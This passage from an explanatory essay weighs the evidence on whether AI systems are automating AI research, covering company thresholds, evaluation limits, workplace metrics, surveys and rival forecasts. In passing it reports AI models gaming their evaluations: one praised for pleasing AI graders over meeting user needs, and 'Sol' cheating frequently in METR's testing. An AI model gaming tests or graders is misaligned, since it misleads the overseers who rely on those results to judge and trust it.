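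A model can meet this threshold and still have poor judgement. In a later post, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) described Astra as very good at hard problems and at pleasing AI graders, but bad at working out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's reading of early feedback. If it is right, a success rate based on an AI judge, like Anthropic's 76%, would make such a model look better than its users find it.

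Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold for automated AI research. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic concluded that the model doesn't cross it and is "not close to substituting" for the company's research scientists and engineers. The card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 cites outside testing by METR that Anthropic says was consistent with its assessment. But the company decides both what the threshold means and whether a model has crossed it. The card for Mythos Preview has a section on how Anthropic made the threshold testable.

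OpenAI and Anthropic set their thresholds at different levels, so their verdicts don't show whose models are better at research. A model that serves as an excellent assistant to every researcher might reach OpenAI's High threshold without being able to replace anyone at Anthropic. Likewise, Anthropic can say without contradiction that Claude greatly speeds up its research staff but is not close to replacing them.

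### Why independent evidence is scarce

Outside researchers could fill some of these gaps, but expert grading is slow and expensive. The shadow evaluations covered only two papers, and their team still spent more than a hundred hours reading logs. Anthropic avoided this work by having Claude grade the coding sessions. OpenAI avoided it in its debugging test by using bugs its researchers had already fixed, so it knew the answers. Only a company with its own record of failed experiments can easily build a test like that.

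A good question also doesn't stay usable for long. Epoch AI's SDPO question became unusable before the study ended because newer models had probably seen the answer. An evaluator can use a question for longer by keeping it secret, but then other researchers can't check whether it was fair.

Even with a good question, an outsider may not be able to test the most relevant model. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it limited the model's help with building leading AI systems. Under the original wording, quoted in Hacker News' *System Card* discussion, Fable 5 would not tell users when it was limiting its help. An evaluator who got a bad result would not have known whether the model was incapable or restricted.

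Anthropic soon changed these limits to work like Fable 5's other safeguards. *Behold Mythos!* reports that software now flags such requests, either refuses them or passes them to the weaker Opus 4.8, and tells the user in both cases. The message prevents an evaluator from mistaking Opus 4.8's work for Fable 5's, but the evaluator still can't measure what Fable 5 could do without the limits. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2026), objected that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while hindering others who tried to do the same. Howard was worried about the balance of power, but the policy also leaves Anthropic as the main source of evidence about its own model.

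Unreported failures make the published evidence look stronger than it is. Developers can leave out AI-written papers that were rejected, and a company can present one successful training job without saying how many similar jobs failed. OpenAI could hand over much of this work if Sol succeeds at nine in ten such jobs, but somebody would have to supervise every attempt if it succeeds at only one in ten. The Luna demonstration is compatible with either success rate. Companies do sometimes report failures, as Anthropic did when its agents' weak-to-strong method didn't help in production training.

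The results of a careful outside study may be out of date by the time it is finished. Someone who began testing GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 would have had about four months before OpenAI released a model with a higher self-improvement rating. Tests can also stop being useful. OpenAI dropped one of its older self-improvement tests because it was nearly saturated, and another because some of its problems turned out to be unsolvable under test conditions. METR could say only that Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

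Finally, most of the people producing the evidence have a stake in the answer. Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that Anthropic published its essay while preparing to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. A claim that AI may soon build itself could attract investors, although the essay's support for a coordinated pause could also invite regulation that costs Anthropic money. A stake can also influence how a company explains its results. In its account of METR's testing, OpenAI suggested that Sol's frequent cheating might reflect better instruction following and training for persistence, which may be true but is also the explanation that reflects best on the company. Some evaluators have a stake too, because they have publicly predicted that automated research will be slow to arrive.

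### Evidence from real work

Measuring how people in AI companies work could avoid some of these problems, because nobody has to invent a test. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics. Some are familiar, such as test scores and staff surveys. Others include the number of researchers, how they spend their time, which high-stakes decisions involve AI, what AI systems are allowed to do, and the share of the research budget spent on capital, such as computers, rather than labour.

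No single metric is reliable. If a company spends a growing share of its budget on computers, it may have replaced researchers with agents, or it may just be paying more for chips. If it also has fewer researchers running more experiments, automation is the more likely explanation. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend using the metrics together, and suggest that companies report the commercially sensitive ones to governments in confidence. They also want companies to record whether AI speeds up safety research as much as other research and how often human reviewers miss AI's errors, neither of which can be measured by testing an agent working alone.

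Epoch AI modelled its list of research tasks on O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American occupations that economists use to study automation. O\*NET describes computer research too broadly to be useful, with tasks such as analysing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software. Epoch AI lists much narrower tasks and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task with little or no human involvement. A 3 means AI does large parts of the task under close direction, and a 4 means it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises.

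On this scale, Sol's work on Luna might score a 4 for setting up and starting a training run, but it would score much lower for designing a post-training recipe. The announcement that Sol had post-trained a model did not distinguish between these two tasks.

The ratings are subjective estimates by Epoch AI's staff, who say there is plenty of room for better methods, such as internal benchmarks. An average rating would also be hard to interpret, because agents may never need to do some of the tasks, such as writing memos to summarise results for colleagues, and a single task that is hard to automate could hold up all the others. Epoch AI adds that future AI systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, and the list would then leave out the work that mattered.

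Surveys measure the speedup more directly but depend on people's guesses. In Anthropic's March 2026 poll, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Respondents had to imagine doing months of work without tools they now use every day. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, and cites METR's finding that programmers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

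In a 2025 experiment with 16 experienced programmers, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each of 246 tasks in their own open-source projects. They took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools were from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current models, but people may still be just as bad at judging their own speed.

Research also doesn't necessarily speed up as much as output does. Anthropic estimates that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added in May 2026, but acknowledges that the eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Human review of the code has become a bottleneck, and staff have come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. Claude also did some work that nobody would otherwise have done, such as more than 800 fixes that made one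 kind of error a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that these would have taken a person four years, but that is a poor measure of time saved because Anthropic would probably not have had anyone do the work.

### Opposed readings of the same record

Anthropic considers three possible futures: AI progress stalls, AI does most of the research while people set its direction, or AI systems build their own successors. It thinks the evidence points towards the second, and it considers a stall unlikely because every ability it can measure has kept improving along the same curve. It suggests that research taste may be another skill that models lack for a while and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. But its only direct measurement of taste is the test on 129 detours, and it concedes that more computing power and data might not produce the judgement of a great researcher.

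In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. Patel had earlier expected superintelligence to take most of a decade or longer, and one of the main reasons for expecting faster progress was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics. A week later, a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859.

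The researcher Ege Erdil still expects full automation to take longer. In a debate that Patel published later that month, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040. Chan and colleagues cite earlier work by Erdil and Barnett as one of the arguments that limited computing power could slow any acceleration.

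Mathematics supports Patel's view because finding a proof that people have sought for generations takes more than diligent execution. A person or model has to find a promising approach and give up the ones that fail. But checking a finished proof by computer takes little computing power, whereas testing whether a new training method works in a leading model can take months and a great many chips. Mathematical success is therefore better evidence that models can produce good research ideas than that they can test them quickly. If computing power is the main constraint, Patel could be right about how soon AI matches the best researchers, and Erdil could still be right that progress won't explode when it does.
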